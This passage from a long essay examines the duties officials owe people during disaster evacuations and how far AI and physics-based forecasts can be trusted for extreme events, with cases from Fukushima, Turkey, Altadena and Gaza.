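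Later cases have widened the duty in some ways. In *Kolyadenko And Others v Russia* (2012), the Court applied it to a flood from a reservoir and again required practical measures to protect the people at risk. The Court's *Guide on case-law of the Convention* (2025) now groups "foreseeable natural disasters" with industrial activities. Verfassungsblog's *A Cyclical, Foreseeable, Worsening Threat* argues that heatwaves belong in that group too, since they come back every summer.

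The European Court of Human Rights has been more cautious about climate change in general. It declared one climate case inadmissible in December 2025, and its climate rulings that year still did not recognise individuals as victims, according to Columbia Law School's *The ECtHR's climate jurisprudence in 2025* (2026). A family living below a damaged dam is therefore in a much stronger legal position than one whose risk is rising slowly along with everybody else's.

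### Six duties and their limits

Monitoring comes first, because officials cannot warn of hazards they do not look for. Residents depend on the state for this, since a family can't staff a post in a mountain gorge all night. International law is moving the same way. The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts legal texts, has written articles on protecting people in disasters, which mention risk assessments and early warning systems. According to *Foregrounding Displacement and Evacuations in the Proposed Treaty* (McAdam and Mulder, 2025), states expected as of May 2025 to turn the articles into a treaty by the end of 2027. No municipality can afford to gauge every stream, but each can tell residents which ones it has left out. In Higashine, people near the Shiromizu would then have known that the city's criteria did not cover their river.

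Officials also owe people a timely warning. A warning respects people's ability to look after themselves only if they still have time to act. The duty continues after the first wave, as the deaths at Tyrnauz on the second day show. But officials cannot owe a warning of something nobody could have foreseen.

People who are told to evacuate should be told why. The *Operational Guidelines on the Protection of Persons in Situations of Natural Disasters*, issued by the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), which coordinates the UN's agencies and other aid organisations, ask authorities to explain, in a language people understand, why an evacuation is necessary and how long it is likely to last. If the reason is a projection, an honest explanation includes its uncertainty. Officials who say "water is coming" when there is a one in twenty chance of water in the street that night are deceiving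 people about their reason to leave, and nineteen times out of twenty the street will stay dry and residents will see that they were misled. A siren cannot convey a probability, so officials have to explain the uncertainty before the flood season starts.

Some people cannot follow an evacuation order without help. Under the IASC guidelines, authorities should therefore identify people with disabilities, older people and patients in advance and provide transport. A 2025 study for Berkeley, California, estimated that a major wildfire would require 262 buses, 48 wheelchair-accessible vans and 66 ambulances for older and infirm residents, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Faster, fiercer wildfires are testing evacuation plans*. When transport cannot arrive in time, authorities may instead help by providing a safe place nearby.

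Fire officials disagree about announcing refuges in advance. In the Miami Herald's *When evacuation fails, should wildfire communities have a backup refuge?*, the fire scientist Michael Gollner warns that refuges could save trapped people but also tempt others to delay, and that firefighters would have to leave the fire to staff them. Michael Wara of Stanford, who lives in a fire-prone town, favours them because his older neighbours may not get out in time. His argument seems stronger for people who could not leave early even if they wanted to, since a refuge cannot tempt them to delay.

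People who leave also give up the chance to guard or save their own homes, so the authorities who move them take on part of that job. The IASC guidelines include protection for homes and possessions and call for evacuees to stay as close to home as safety allows. Under Principle 6 of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Internal Displacement* (1998), displacement must last no longer than circumstances require. McAdam and Mulder report that 9.8 million people displaced by disasters were still unable to return at the end of 2024. People should return only when it is safe, so officials need as good a forecast to let them back as to send them away. A town repeats the mistake made at Tyrnauz if it stops running its flood model once everyone has left and reopens the roads when the sky clears.

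Finally, officials are accountable for the outcome, and they owe different things to people they moved needlessly and people they failed to move. After a missed event, survivors are entitled to an independent investigation that the authorities start themselves. The one at Tyrnauz established only that a building had collapsed on Budayev. Victims have no right to a conviction. In an earlier case about campers hit by a flood at an official campsite in Spain, the European Court accepted compensation from an administrative tribunal after criminal proceedings had found no official liable.

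An evacuation that proves unnecessary may not have wronged anyone. Principle 6 of the UN Guiding Principles on Internal Displacement treats evacuation in a disaster as arbitrary displacement unless people's safety and health require it. This rule makes sense only if the need depends on what officials knew at the time, since otherwise every false alarm would break it. The case for compensating people who lost income still holds, because it does not depend on any official being at fault.

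European courts mainly enforce the duties that protect life. The other duties depend more on guidance such as the Guiding Principles, which are not a treaty. A foreword in the Brookings edition (2016) presents them as a standard, based on existing law, to guide governments and aid agencies. A town that doesn't give reasons for its decisions or guard evacuated homes may therefore face only criticism.

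### When people refuse to go

The IASC guidelines allow forced evacuation on three conditions. The law must provide for it. It must be absolutely necessary to meet a serious and imminent threat to life or health that milder measures would not avert. And, as far as possible, officials must first inform and consult the people concerned. Aid organisations should take part only if nobody can avert the threat without them.

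The paternalist case for force is that people misjudge the danger. Todd Lando, a fire battalion chief in Marin County, California, describes residents who say they would rather stay at home or flee on foot than risk sitting in traffic. In *Wildfire survival improved by getting in car and leaving early* (2026), he cites the 2018 Camp Fire around the town of Paradise as evidence against this view. Most of the 85 people killed died at or near their homes. Eight died in vehicles, none because of congestion, while thousands sat in traffic and survived. If he is right, these residents are taking a risk they do not want to take, because they have mistaken the safer option for the more dangerous one.

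In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill thought that an officer could seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall in the river. But if the bridge was merely risky, Mill thought the officer should warn him and let him choose. Most projections are like the second case. At the invented town's threshold, nearly everyone removed by force would have been removed for nothing. Lando's evidence also shows a mistake that officials could correct by talking to people, as he is trying to do.

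Forcing people to leave is easier to justify when staying endangers others. Someone who stays may later call for help, and the crew that answers risks its life. Officials can announce that nobody will come after a certain hour, but many crews would probably still answer a call from a burning house. Children have not chosen the risk. The IASC guidelines make a child's best interests a primary consideration in every decision that concerns them, and also ask that children leave with a parent or guardian where possible, so an order to remove a child often compels an adult to leave too.

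Neither argument applies to an adult who lives alone, understands the forecast and accepts that nobody will come to rescue her. She may have good reasons for staying. For a frail person, the journey may be more dangerous than staying, as it was for many care-home residents near Fukushima. Farmers may lose their animals if they leave. The Guiding Principles also oblige states to protect Indigenous peoples, pastoralists and others who depend on their land against displacement. Some people who refuse to leave have no real choice. The IASC guidelines suggest asking people why they do not want to go. They may have no car, or nowhere to take the dog. If officials solve these problems, they may not need the police to enforce the evacuation.

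The arguments support two thresholds. A fairly low probability of harm can justify an evacuation order that people may refuse, but physically removing a competent adult requires near certainty or a serious danger to someone else. A town that uses the same threshold for both will either force people out too readily or advise them too late.

### Consent to a projection nobody can inspect

Patients can consent to an operation without reading the trial data because a doctor explains the risks and alternatives, other doctors can give a second opinion, and someone independent has checked the treatment. Residents asked to leave because of a model's output need something similar. They should know how likely the hazard is at their own address, how often such forecasts have been right, and what the model leaves out. They also need to be able to question someone independent of both the vendor and the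 mayor.

Residents can challenge a model without being able to run it. In Waikōloa Village, Hawaii, a study for the county found that a full evacuation would take more than four hours and that a second two-lane road, which residents had long wanted, could slow the evacuation. Civil Beat's *Another road won't help Waikōloa in a wildfire evacuation, study finds* (2026) reports that critics said the consultants had wrongly assumed which neighbouring roads would be closed. The critics may be wrong, but this is a reasonable kind of objection because people who drive those roads every day may know things about them that the consultants do not.

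Such a dispute takes months, so it has to happen before the fire. Even then, residents who approve a plan in March have not agreed to leave on a particular night in August, and others will have moved in since. At two in the morning, people can only decide whether to trust the officials, based on what the officials disclosed earlier. Commercial secrecy makes this harder. Hitachi's licence to forecast flooding in Higashine covers customers under contract, so a resident could receive an order that relied on a map she had no right to see. She could reasonably hesitate, and the city would have a weaker case for forcing her out because it had not properly informed her.

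### Equal warning, equal risk or priority

In the Eaton Fire of January 2025, people in east Altadena, near Los Angeles, received early warnings and none died. The evacuation order for west Altadena came several hours later, and 19 people died there, according to Utah Public Radio's *UnDisciplined* (2026). That gap led to a civil-rights investigation. A natural conclusion is that officials owe every neighbourhood the same amount of warning.

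People who need longer to evacuate are less safe than others given the same notice. Suppose, as in an example from Cova (2021), that a fire is reported two miles from a community, moving at one mile an hour, and the community needs an hour and a half to get out. Officials have half an hour to spare. A village that needs four hours, as Waikōloa may, would have needed its order two hours before the fire was reported. To give both places the same chance of escape, officials must order the village out while a fire is further away and less likely to arrive, so its residents will have more false alarms. The wider public should help bear this extra burden, since most residents had no say in how many roads their town has.

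People least able to leave should also get priority, as the IASC guidelines recommend when transport is short. This does not require valuing a frail person's life more highly, because a seat on a bus does more for someone with no other way out than for someone with a car. According to the Berkeley study, however, ambulances and other rescue vehicles would further clog the streets, so priority works best when those who need help leave before the general evacuation order.

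A 2026 study of American wildfires can help identify places that need earlier warnings. Caitlin Fong and three colleagues counted the roads out of each community and compared them with 342 wildfire deaths between 2008 and 2024. UC Santa Barbara's *Six roads to safety* reports that deaths fall sharply as the number of exits rises to about six, after which more roads help little. Some 17.7 million Americans live in communities of under 50,000 people that fall below that threshold, and 2.5 million of them also face high wildfire hazard. There are also 528 places with no major road out, which may overlap with these communities. The findings describe a statistical pattern in past deaths and do not project the course of any particular fire.

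The threshold is less certain than it sounds. Lahaina with four exits, Paradise with six and Berry Creek with two account for 181 of the deaths, more than half. Paradise is exactly at the threshold, so one more road there might have moved it. Fong replies in effect that the threshold held across regions and community sizes, and calls it "a structural constraint, not a demographic one".

Lando disagrees, pointing out that the study did not examine where people died or whether they had tried to leave, and that places with few exits also tend to have older residents and poorer warnings. The method supports his complaint. Fong told Hawaii Public Radio, in *Why 6 is the magic number of evacuation routes for wildfire survival* (2026), that her team assigned each death to the community where the person lived. *Wildfire Evacuation Risk Across U.S. Communities*, the map that accompanies the study,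 counts any road that crosses a community's boundary, so a wide valley road and a mountain track score the same. Road counts may therefore partly reflect residents' age and poorer warnings. But Lando also wants earlier evacuation triggers where exits are few, so the dispute matters more to a county deciding whether to build a road than to one deciding whom to warn first.

The choice of risk measure can change which places come first. *Integrating social vulnerability with structure density and hazard* (McEvoy, Dunn and Metlen, 2026) added factors such as household make-up, housing and transport to wildfire risk scores for about 1,000 communities in the American Northwest. Assessed risk rose for 459 of them and fell for 541, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Hundreds of Northwest communities at higher wildfire risk than previously thought* (2026). A state that ranked towns by exposure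 alone would put Bend ahead of towns such as Warm Springs, which are slightly less exposed to fire but have fewer resources, and whose residents would probably suffer more if one came.

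## When does a projection deserve to be relied on?

Officials who order people out on the strength of a projection, or tell them they may stay, need good reason to trust it before the hazard arrives, since they cannot judge a model by one night's outcome. Five conditions bear on whether it deserves their trust:

1. The projection is calibrated for this hazard in this place. A model that does well on large European rivers may do badly on a mountain stream.
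2. Someone has tested it on events worse than those it was built from, since these are often the events that call for an evacuation.
3. Officials know how it tends to fail, above all whether it overstates or understates the danger.
4. Its inputs arrive in time, and the tests used only data that forecasters would have had on the night.
5. It measures what the decision depends on. The level of the Mogami told Higashine little about the Shiromizu.

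Few projections meet all five conditions, but one that doesn't can still be useful for getting buses ready, as in Katori. The conditions matter more when an action is harder to undo and when officials have little other evidence.

### Record-breaking weather

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, and they run much faster than physics-based models. It is unclear whether they can forecast weather more extreme than anything they learned from. Researchers gave opposite answers in 2026, partly because they disagreed about how to count mistakes.

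Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They defined a record as any temperature or wind speed more extreme than every value for the same place and calendar month in 1979–2017, roughly the AI models' training period. On land in 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each map square and time separately.

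Over the whole year, the AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES, but on record-breaking events HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in short-range forecasts. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the worst value in the training data. They also tended to go wrong on the same events, so agreement among three AI forecasts is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

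Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that testing only on days when a record fell favours models that forecast too many records, because their false alarms never count. Their additional tests, some of which did count false alarms, still favoured HRES. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer AI model, Aurora, on the weather of 2022. It reports miss and false-alarm rates for forecasts one to ten days ahead, which the table converts into numbers of forecasts for every 100 records that occurred.

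| Model | Heat records forecast correctly | Heat false alarms | Wind records forecast correctly | Wind false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53 | 99 | 38 | 62 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 30 | 30 | 9 | 19 |
| Aurora (AI) | 27 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 18 | 18 | 4 | 14 |

HRES caught 26 more heat records than Aurora and raised 88 more false alarms. It ranked best on a score that ignores false alarms, but worst at longer lead times on a score that can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. In the hypothetical town from the cost-loss example, failing to evacuate was 39 times as bad as evacuating needlessly, so a mayor who used the second score would probably choose the wrong model.

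Much of the difference came from how often the models forecast records. The AI models forecast them too rarely, while HRES forecast cold and wind records about as often as they occurred and heat records too often. After allowing for this, Biegert and colleagues found that the models' forecasts were about equally informative about extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) made a similar correction and found GraphCast and Fuxi more informative than HRES in most settings. A town could make a crude version of the correction by acting when an AI forecast comes close to a record instead of waiting for it to pass one. But both teams fitted their corrections to the same events they scored, and a town facing its first flood of a given size has no past floods of that size to fit a correction to.

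All these models issue a single figure. Weather services also run ensembles, which are sets of dozens of slightly different forecasts, and use the share that shows an event as its probability. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. Records also happened about 1.5 times as often as ECMWF's probabilities implied, while WeatherNext 2's probabilities were close to right. A standard statistical correction reduced ECMWF's share to 9% to 16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often.

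This is the best evidence so far that an AI forecast can be calibrated for extremes, but it covers one year and one variable. Temperature varies smoothly from place to place, unlike the rain and wind that cause most evacuations. The results also depend on which reconstruction of the weather is treated as the truth. The main one contained 795,818 heat records for 2022 and the other 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI ensembles lost much of their advantage when tested against the second reconstruction. They beat ECMWF again when tested against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. In that test, 50% to 52% of station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for ECMWF.

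Sebastian Engelke, who worked on the first study, said in a May press release (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. The later results weaken that claim for heat. Still, most AI models get their starting conditions from physics-based systems, which is a good reason to keep those systems running.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

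Researchers can test whether a model can handle unprecedented events by removing the worst events from its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, leaving out every sample in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they trained the same model on the full data and on data from which they removed the same number of samples at random but kept the strong cyclones. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

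The versions of the model trained on strong storms forecast the 20 storms fairly well, though they projected them as somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals, while the real storms went below 970. When a forecast started with a storm that was already strong, this version projected that the storm would weaken. It did as well as the others on the storms' tracks, weaker cyclones and global weather, so ordinary accuracy checks would not have revealed the problem, and the forecasts contained no sign of it. Officials relying on this version would have prepared for a Category 3 storm when a Category 5 was coming.

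More hopefully, when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model could still forecast many of them there, apparently because it had learned from the other ocean. Strong storms outside the tropics didn't help, since they work differently. A model needs examples of the same kind of event, but these may come from another region.

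Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested recent AI ensembles in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast a cyclone's position better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN tended to underestimate peak winds, while ECMWF's error in wind strength stayed below 10%. An official therefore has good reason to rely on FGN when deciding which stretch of coast to evacuate, but should use the physics-based forecast when deciding how far inland to clear, because stronger winds push more seawater ashore.

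### River floods and the places nobody measures

Google's river-flood model is trained on data from river gauges around the world and used to forecast floods on rivers that have none. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google tested it on gauges left out of its training, to represent unmeasured rivers. Its forecasts of extreme floods up to five days ahead were at least about as reliable as the same-day estimates of the European Commission's Global Flood Awareness System. By late 2025 Google said the service covered 150 countries and two billion people, and it has since expanded to flash floods in cities.

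The most recent outside comparison, *AIFL* (2026), comes from the makers of a rival model. It tests their model against Google's published results at 1,218 gauges, and Google's did better at 695 of them (57%). They attribute part of Google's lead to its use of several sources of rainfall data, which reduces extreme failures where measurements are sparse. These overall results are little help to a particular town, and only a town with a gauge can find out which model suits its river. The *Nature* paper also counts a flood as extreme if it comes about once in one to ten years, and many floods of that size warrant sandbags more than an evacuation.

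Withholding gauges is a sensible way to imitate an unmeasured river, but people chose where to build those gauges, so the rivers that have them may differ from those that don't. Poorer countries tend to have fewer publicly available river records. Weather forecasts have a similar gap. The AI ensembles' improvement on ECMWF was largest over Asia and smallest over Africa and the southern regions outside the tropics, where one of the two ensembles barely improved forecasts of record heat. Errors are also harder to find in such places because nobody has the measurements that would show them, so a lack of known failures in a valley without gauges is not a reason to trust a model there. A few observers upstream, like the posts that Tyrnauz never got, would warn the town and show over the years whether the model works.

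Tests can also overstate a model's accuracy by giving it information that forecasters would not have yet in a real emergency. Zhang and colleagues point out that many AI models start from reconstructed weather data, which includes observations made up to nine hours after the forecast's nominal starting time, compared with three hours for HRES. Hitachi's test in Higashine avoided this problem by using the rainfall forecasts from the time. A model can also lack a crucial input, as Japan's radiation system SPEEDI did when it had no measurements of what the Fukushima reactors were releasing.

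### Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey

An earthquake alert may come only seconds before the shaking, which is too late to evacuate a city but can give people time to get under a table. Google's alert system for Android uses phones that are lying still as sensors, and they send a report to Google when they detect shaking. When enough phones in an area report shaking, an algorithm estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude and alerts phones further away before the strongest shaking reaches them. The "Be Aware" alert for light shaking looks like an ordinary notification, while the "Take Action" alert fills the screen and sounds an alarm even if the phone is on silent.

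At 4:17 a.m. on 6 February 2023, an earthquake of magnitude 7.8 struck southern Turkey. That earthquake and another that day killed more than 50,000 people. Conditions suited Google's Android earthquake alert system, since the region had many Android phones and most were probably lying still. In July 2025, Google's researchers reported in *Science* that the system had estimated the magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. The real earthquake released more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of that size. According to the BBC, Google sent only 469 "Take Action" alerts, although about ten million people were close enough to have received one. About half a million people got a quieter alert, which would not have woken many of them.

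The researchers then revised the algorithm and reran it on the first earthquake, where it produced ten million "Take Action" alerts and 67 million "Be Aware" alerts. This shows that the phones had collected enough data to justify a strong warning, and that the fault lay in how the algorithm interpreted the data. It does not show that the new algorithm will work next time, because the team already knew the right answer. A better test would use large earthquakes that played no part in the revision, but few have struck where many people carry Android phones. The rerun also cannot show how many people would have woken up and reached cover.

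Large earthquakes take tens of seconds to unfold, so early estimates tend to be too low, and a user who knows this should treat a mild alert as a minimum. People in Turkey could not have known this. Google had told the BBC in 2023 that the system performed well. In the earth-science magazine Eos (2024), Monique Kuglitsch and colleagues criticised the company for not explaining how well the system worked or what had gone wrong. They contrasted Google's system with ShakeAlert, a United States government system whose workings are far more open. Google did not publish the estimates for more than two years, and during that time anyone elsewhere who relied on the alerts did so without knowing about their most serious failure.

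### Counting phones instead of people

Some projections go wrong because they rely on a proxy for what officials need to know. Human Rights Watch described an example in a September 2024 question-and-answer document on the digital tools the Israeli army was using in Gaza. One tool used mobile phone locations to estimate to what extent residents had left northern neighbourhoods that the army had told them to evacuate. Human Rights Watch based its account on public statements, press reports and material the army had put online, and had no access to the tool.

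The army's tool used the presence of phones to estimate whether people were still there. Human Rights Watch argued that phone-mast data is too imprecise for such decisions, especially with electricity and networks failing across Gaza. Suppose a district has 10,000 residents and 4,000 connected phones, so analysts count 2.5 people for each phone. If a power cut then disconnects 3,000 phones, the remaining 1,000 imply 2,500 people, and the district looks three-quarters empty even though nobody has left.

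The error also grows where it does the most harm, because bombing cuts power and destroys phone masts. The most heavily bombed districts may therefore look the emptiest. Civilians who stay after a warning keep their protection under the laws of war, but a commander who believes they have gone may attack in a way he otherwise would not.

The army's general position is that its data tools support analysts and do not replace their judgement. Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha, who oversaw the monitoring, told The New York Times in October 2023 that the system was not perfect but gave officers the information they needed to make a decision. Analysts can correct a proxy only if they have something else to check it against, such as aerial observation or calls to residents. The public record does not show how often officers made such checks.

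A civilian evacuation could go wrong in the same way without anyone intending harm. A county that tracks phones leaving a flood zone may send the last buses home when the map looks empty, though the people still there are disproportionately those without a phone, who may well be the oldest and poorest. Systems that read social media have the same weakness. Chun, Octavianti and colleagues (2024) warn in *Transforming disaster risk reduction with AI and big data* that these systems can marginalise people who seldom use digital media. Officials can correct for this by first checking the addresses of residents they know need help, whatever the map shows.

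### Does an official have to understand the model?

Hardly any mayor could explain how a conventional weather model such as HRES works, so requiring officials to understand every model they rely on would rule out nearly all weather forecasts. People often trust experts whose claims they cannot check. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested in 2001 that laypeople can reasonably decide which experts to trust by considering their arguments, credentials, interests and past record, and whether other experts agree. Most of this carries over to models. Officials can look at a model's past performance, ask who sells it, and find out whether anyone independent has tested it.

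When a model has a long record, people can rely on its past performance without understanding how it works. A town with thirty years of forecasts for its river need not care whether physics or AI produced them. But evacuations often concern events with almost no record. Understanding the model helps in those cases, because an engineer who knows its assumptions can judge whether they still hold when the river is higher than ever. This is a reason to trust physics-based models in unprecedented conditions more than their record alone would justify. It does not prove that they will do better, as the 2022 heat records show.

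Kuglitsch and colleagues advise developers to use models that people can interpret, or else to add methods that explain a complex model's results. Chun and colleagues want systems to be as explainable as possible when the stakes are high, as in controlling floodgates. Officials should prefer an interpretable model if it forecasts as well as a complex one, but if it forecasts worse, choosing it would mean accepting more deaths for an explanation that few of them could evaluate during a storm. Avantika Gori, an engineer, says in Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* that systematic evaluation matters all the more because researchers often cannot see how large AI models reach their predictions. Such evaluation requires access to the models, but Zhang told Physics World that some of the newest are not publicly available.

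A good forecaster can say that she has never seen a storm like this and that her estimate is a guess. The output of the FourCastNet version trained without strong storms included no such warning. Software could flag conditions outside the training data, but it would have missed the forecasts that started before the storms became extreme, and those also underestimated the storms. A physics-based forecast running alongside might have shown that something was wrong. An official who sees the two forecasts differ by two storm categories should plan for the worse one and call a forecaster, even if she doesn't know which is right.

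Officials can rely on a model they do not understand if someone independent has tested it on the relevant kind of event and told them how it fails. Otherwise, they should treat its output as a reason to look for more evidence. When there is no time to look, they may still have to act on the output, and the cost-loss rule usually favours doing so if leaving is safe and staying could be deadly.

### Chatbots and flood warnings in six African countries

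A sound forecast can still mislead people if it is distorted before it reaches them. Residents increasingly ask chatbots what to do, and a chatbot may repeat a warning with no way to check whether it still applies. Hezron Ochiel, a Kenyan communication researcher, described a small test of this in the Mail & Guardian in 2026. He asked generative AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity, urgent flood questions that a family in Kenya, Mozambique, Ghana, Malawi, Nigeria or Tanzania might ask. The scenarios included water entering the house at night, a phone battery running out, conflicting evacuation advice and a person who could not move easily.

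Most of the 36 responses gave useful first advice, such as moving children to higher ground. The systems did worse at determining whether a warning was in force for the family's area. Some could not establish who had issued a warning, where it applied or when it expired, and some presented seasonal forecasts or old alerts in ways a reader could mistake for a current local warning. Some gave emergency contacts without verifying them enough. In the best answers, the system said it could not confirm a current warning and sent the user to the national weather or disaster agency.

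Ochiel calls the study exploratory. He tested the platforms unevenly and did not set out to rank them, and his article does not say how many responses had each fault, so it cannot show how common the problem is. But the mistake he describes is plausible and could be dangerous. A family that mistakes last month's alert for tonight's may set out through floodwater unnecessarily, and a family told there is no warning may stay when the chatbot has just failed to find the warning. Weather agencies could make both mistakes less likely by publishing each warning in a form that software can read, with its issuer, area and expiry time attached.

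## What went wrong where officials did not use an available projection?

Critics say officials failed to use sound projections in Japan in 2011, Luxembourg in 2021 and California in 2025, though people still dispute how much difference the information would have made. None of the tools was AI. In all three cases it matters when the projection was produced, because officials can be faulted for not using it only if it existed when they made their decision.

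### Fukushima: a direction without a dose

SPEEDI, the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information, is a physical model of how wind carries radioactive material away from a damaged plant and what dose people on the ground would receive. The dose calculation requires the amount of material the plant is releasing, which another system, the Emergency Response Support System (ERSS), normally supplies from the reactors' instruments.

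The link failed on 11 March 2011. A device that relayed the data was in a building without an emergency generator. Workers had tried to connect it to a backup battery in November 2010, but their cable was too short and nobody finished the job. A longer cable would have helped only briefly, because the battery could have run out after about two hours and the government's own data line failed that afternoon. This account comes from *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, a chapter of the final report by the government's investigation committee.

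The operators instead ran SPEEDI every hour as if the plant were releasing one becquerel an hour, a tiny unit amount. Let *k*₁(*x*) be the dose at place *x* from a unit release in the first hour, which depends on the weather, and *Q*₁ the amount the plant really released in that hour. The total dose at *x* is then

*D*(*x*) = *Q*₁*k*₁(*x*) + *Q*₂*k*₂(*x*) + …

The hourly runs give every value of *k* but no value of *Q*. A town can use them to tell whether a release in a given hour would pass over it, but not how much radiation would arrive. They also can't be added up into a map of total contamination. If the wind blows out to sea for twenty hours and inland for one, the land may end up clean or badly contaminated, depending on how much escaped in that one hour.

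The committee's chapter sets these runs beside the government's orders.

| Government order | Direction of the plume in SPEEDI's hourly runs |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 21:23: leave within 3 km | Out to sea until 05:00 |
| 12 March, 05:44: leave within 10 km | Out to sea until noon, south from 13:00, west from 15:00, northwest to north from 16:00 |
| 12 March, 18:25: leave within 20 km | North at first, then mostly out to sea until 10:00 the next day |
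| 15 March, 11:00: stay indoors at 20 to 30 km | Southwest at first, then west to northwest from 13:00 until 02:00 |

After the 10 km order, Namie town officials moved their offices to Tsushima, a district in the town's northwest, and directed residents there. Kazushige Takahashi, who lived about 10 km from the plant, drove to Tsushima with his wife and son. He recalls in Asahi Shimbun's *Without SPEEDI, residents fled in direction of radiation* that evacuees cooked outdoors and children played outside. He says most people thought only about how far they were from the plant.

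Using SPEEDI's projections would probably not have kept Namie's residents away from Tsushima that morning. The hourly runs covered only the next two hours and showed the plume over the sea until noon. An official who found them reassuring might have kept people near the plant at home. By 15:00 the wind had turned, workers had vented gas from one reactor, and a monitoring post 5.6 km northwest of the plant had recorded 1,590 microsieverts an hour. The circular evacuation zones were crude, but they protected people if the wind changed direction.

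The case for using SPEEDI is much stronger for 15 March, when the plant released a great deal of radioactive material and the wind again blew inland. At 02:32 the emergency centre near the plant received a 24-hour projection that showed radiation rising south of the plant from dawn and northwest of it in the evening. At 06:51 the nuclear safety agency's emergency centre received another, which it had requested after an explosion at the plant. It showed radioactive iodine settling on the land to the northwest. The mayor of Namie, who had neither projection, decided that morning to move everyone to the city of Nihonmatsu. The investigation committee thinks residents who set out around 15:00 probably travelled in the same direction as the plume. With the projections, the town could have hurried people out before noon or kept them indoors until the plume had passed.

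Officials did use SPEEDI that day to decide where to measure radiation. The education and science ministry, which was in charge of the system, later reported that the forecast had helped it send a monitoring team straight to the northwest. That evening a ministry car measured 330 microsieverts an hour in Namie. If that rate had held, someone outdoors would have received 20 millisieverts, the yearly dose at which Japan ordered people out, in about two and a half days. The ministry trusted the forecast enough to send a team into the area, but nobody passed it to the people living there.

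In *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, Masamichi Chino, a scientist at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, later compared the runs with readings from Fukushima's monitoring posts. He found that SPEEDI had the plume's movements broadly right, with lags of up to about three hours, but did badly in nearly still air, when small amounts drifted in several directions at once. Chino helped develop SPEEDI and so has an interest in its reputation, but the prefecture published the readings, so others can repeat the comparison. A two-hour lag makes little difference to a mayor planning the day at seven in the morning, but it could matter a lot to a family choosing a road at three in the afternoon.

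### Why nobody passed the forecast on

Many officials assumed that SPEEDI had no use in an evacuation once the release data was missing, according to the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012). A monitoring guideline provided for running it without that data, but the agencies had never agreed whether the guideline applied to evacuations. They had also never settled who would run the system and publish its results if the emergency centre near the plant stopped working. On 16 March ministers and officials met to divide up the monitoring work, and nobody mentioned SPEEDI. The ministry then told the Nuclear Safety Commission, the government's advisers, to operate it from then on, but the commission did not understand that it had taken over the system.

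Officials kept most of the results unpublished until late April. By mid-April the agencies had nearly agreed to disclose the unit runs only if someone requested them under the information disclosure law, and to withhold the runs that used assumed releases because they might confuse people. Yukio Edano, the chief cabinet secretary, overruled them on 25 April and ordered them to publish everything. The ministry's own inquiry defended its conduct in July 2012. *SPEEDI report deepens suspicions* (2012), a Japan Times editorial, complained that the inquiry could not establish whether ministry staff had even discussed publishing the forecasts to help people evacuate.

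The committee concluded that with the projections, towns and residents could have chosen a better time or direction to leave. But NAIIC, a separate commission set up by Japan's parliament, held that without release data the projections were not accurate or reliable enough for drawing evacuation zones. It also pointed out that the public had misunderstood the estimate released on 23 March. The Nuclear Safety Commission had produced it by working backwards from measurements, but many people thought the government had it during the first days and hid it.

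These findings can be reconciled. NAIIC is right about boundaries, because officials cannot draw a zone at a chosen dose from runs that do not estimate doses. Choosing when to leave requires only the plume's direction and rough timing, which SPEEDI gave fairly well on 15 March. The committee's claim is sound for that day, but weak for the move to Tsushima three days earlier.

Better use of SPEEDI would probably have spared most residents only a small dose. NAIIC cites an estimate that 0.7% of about 14,000 people from three of the more contaminated towns and villages received 10 millisieverts or more from outside the body in the first four months. In late March, after a SPEEDI calculation suggested high thyroid doses beyond the evacuation zone, officials tested children in Iwaki, Kawamata and Iitate and found none above the screening level. The hurried evacuation did more measurable harm,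 as the care-home deaths show. Residents certainly lost the chance to weigh the risk themselves, and many stopped trusting the government.

### Why the regulator chose measurements

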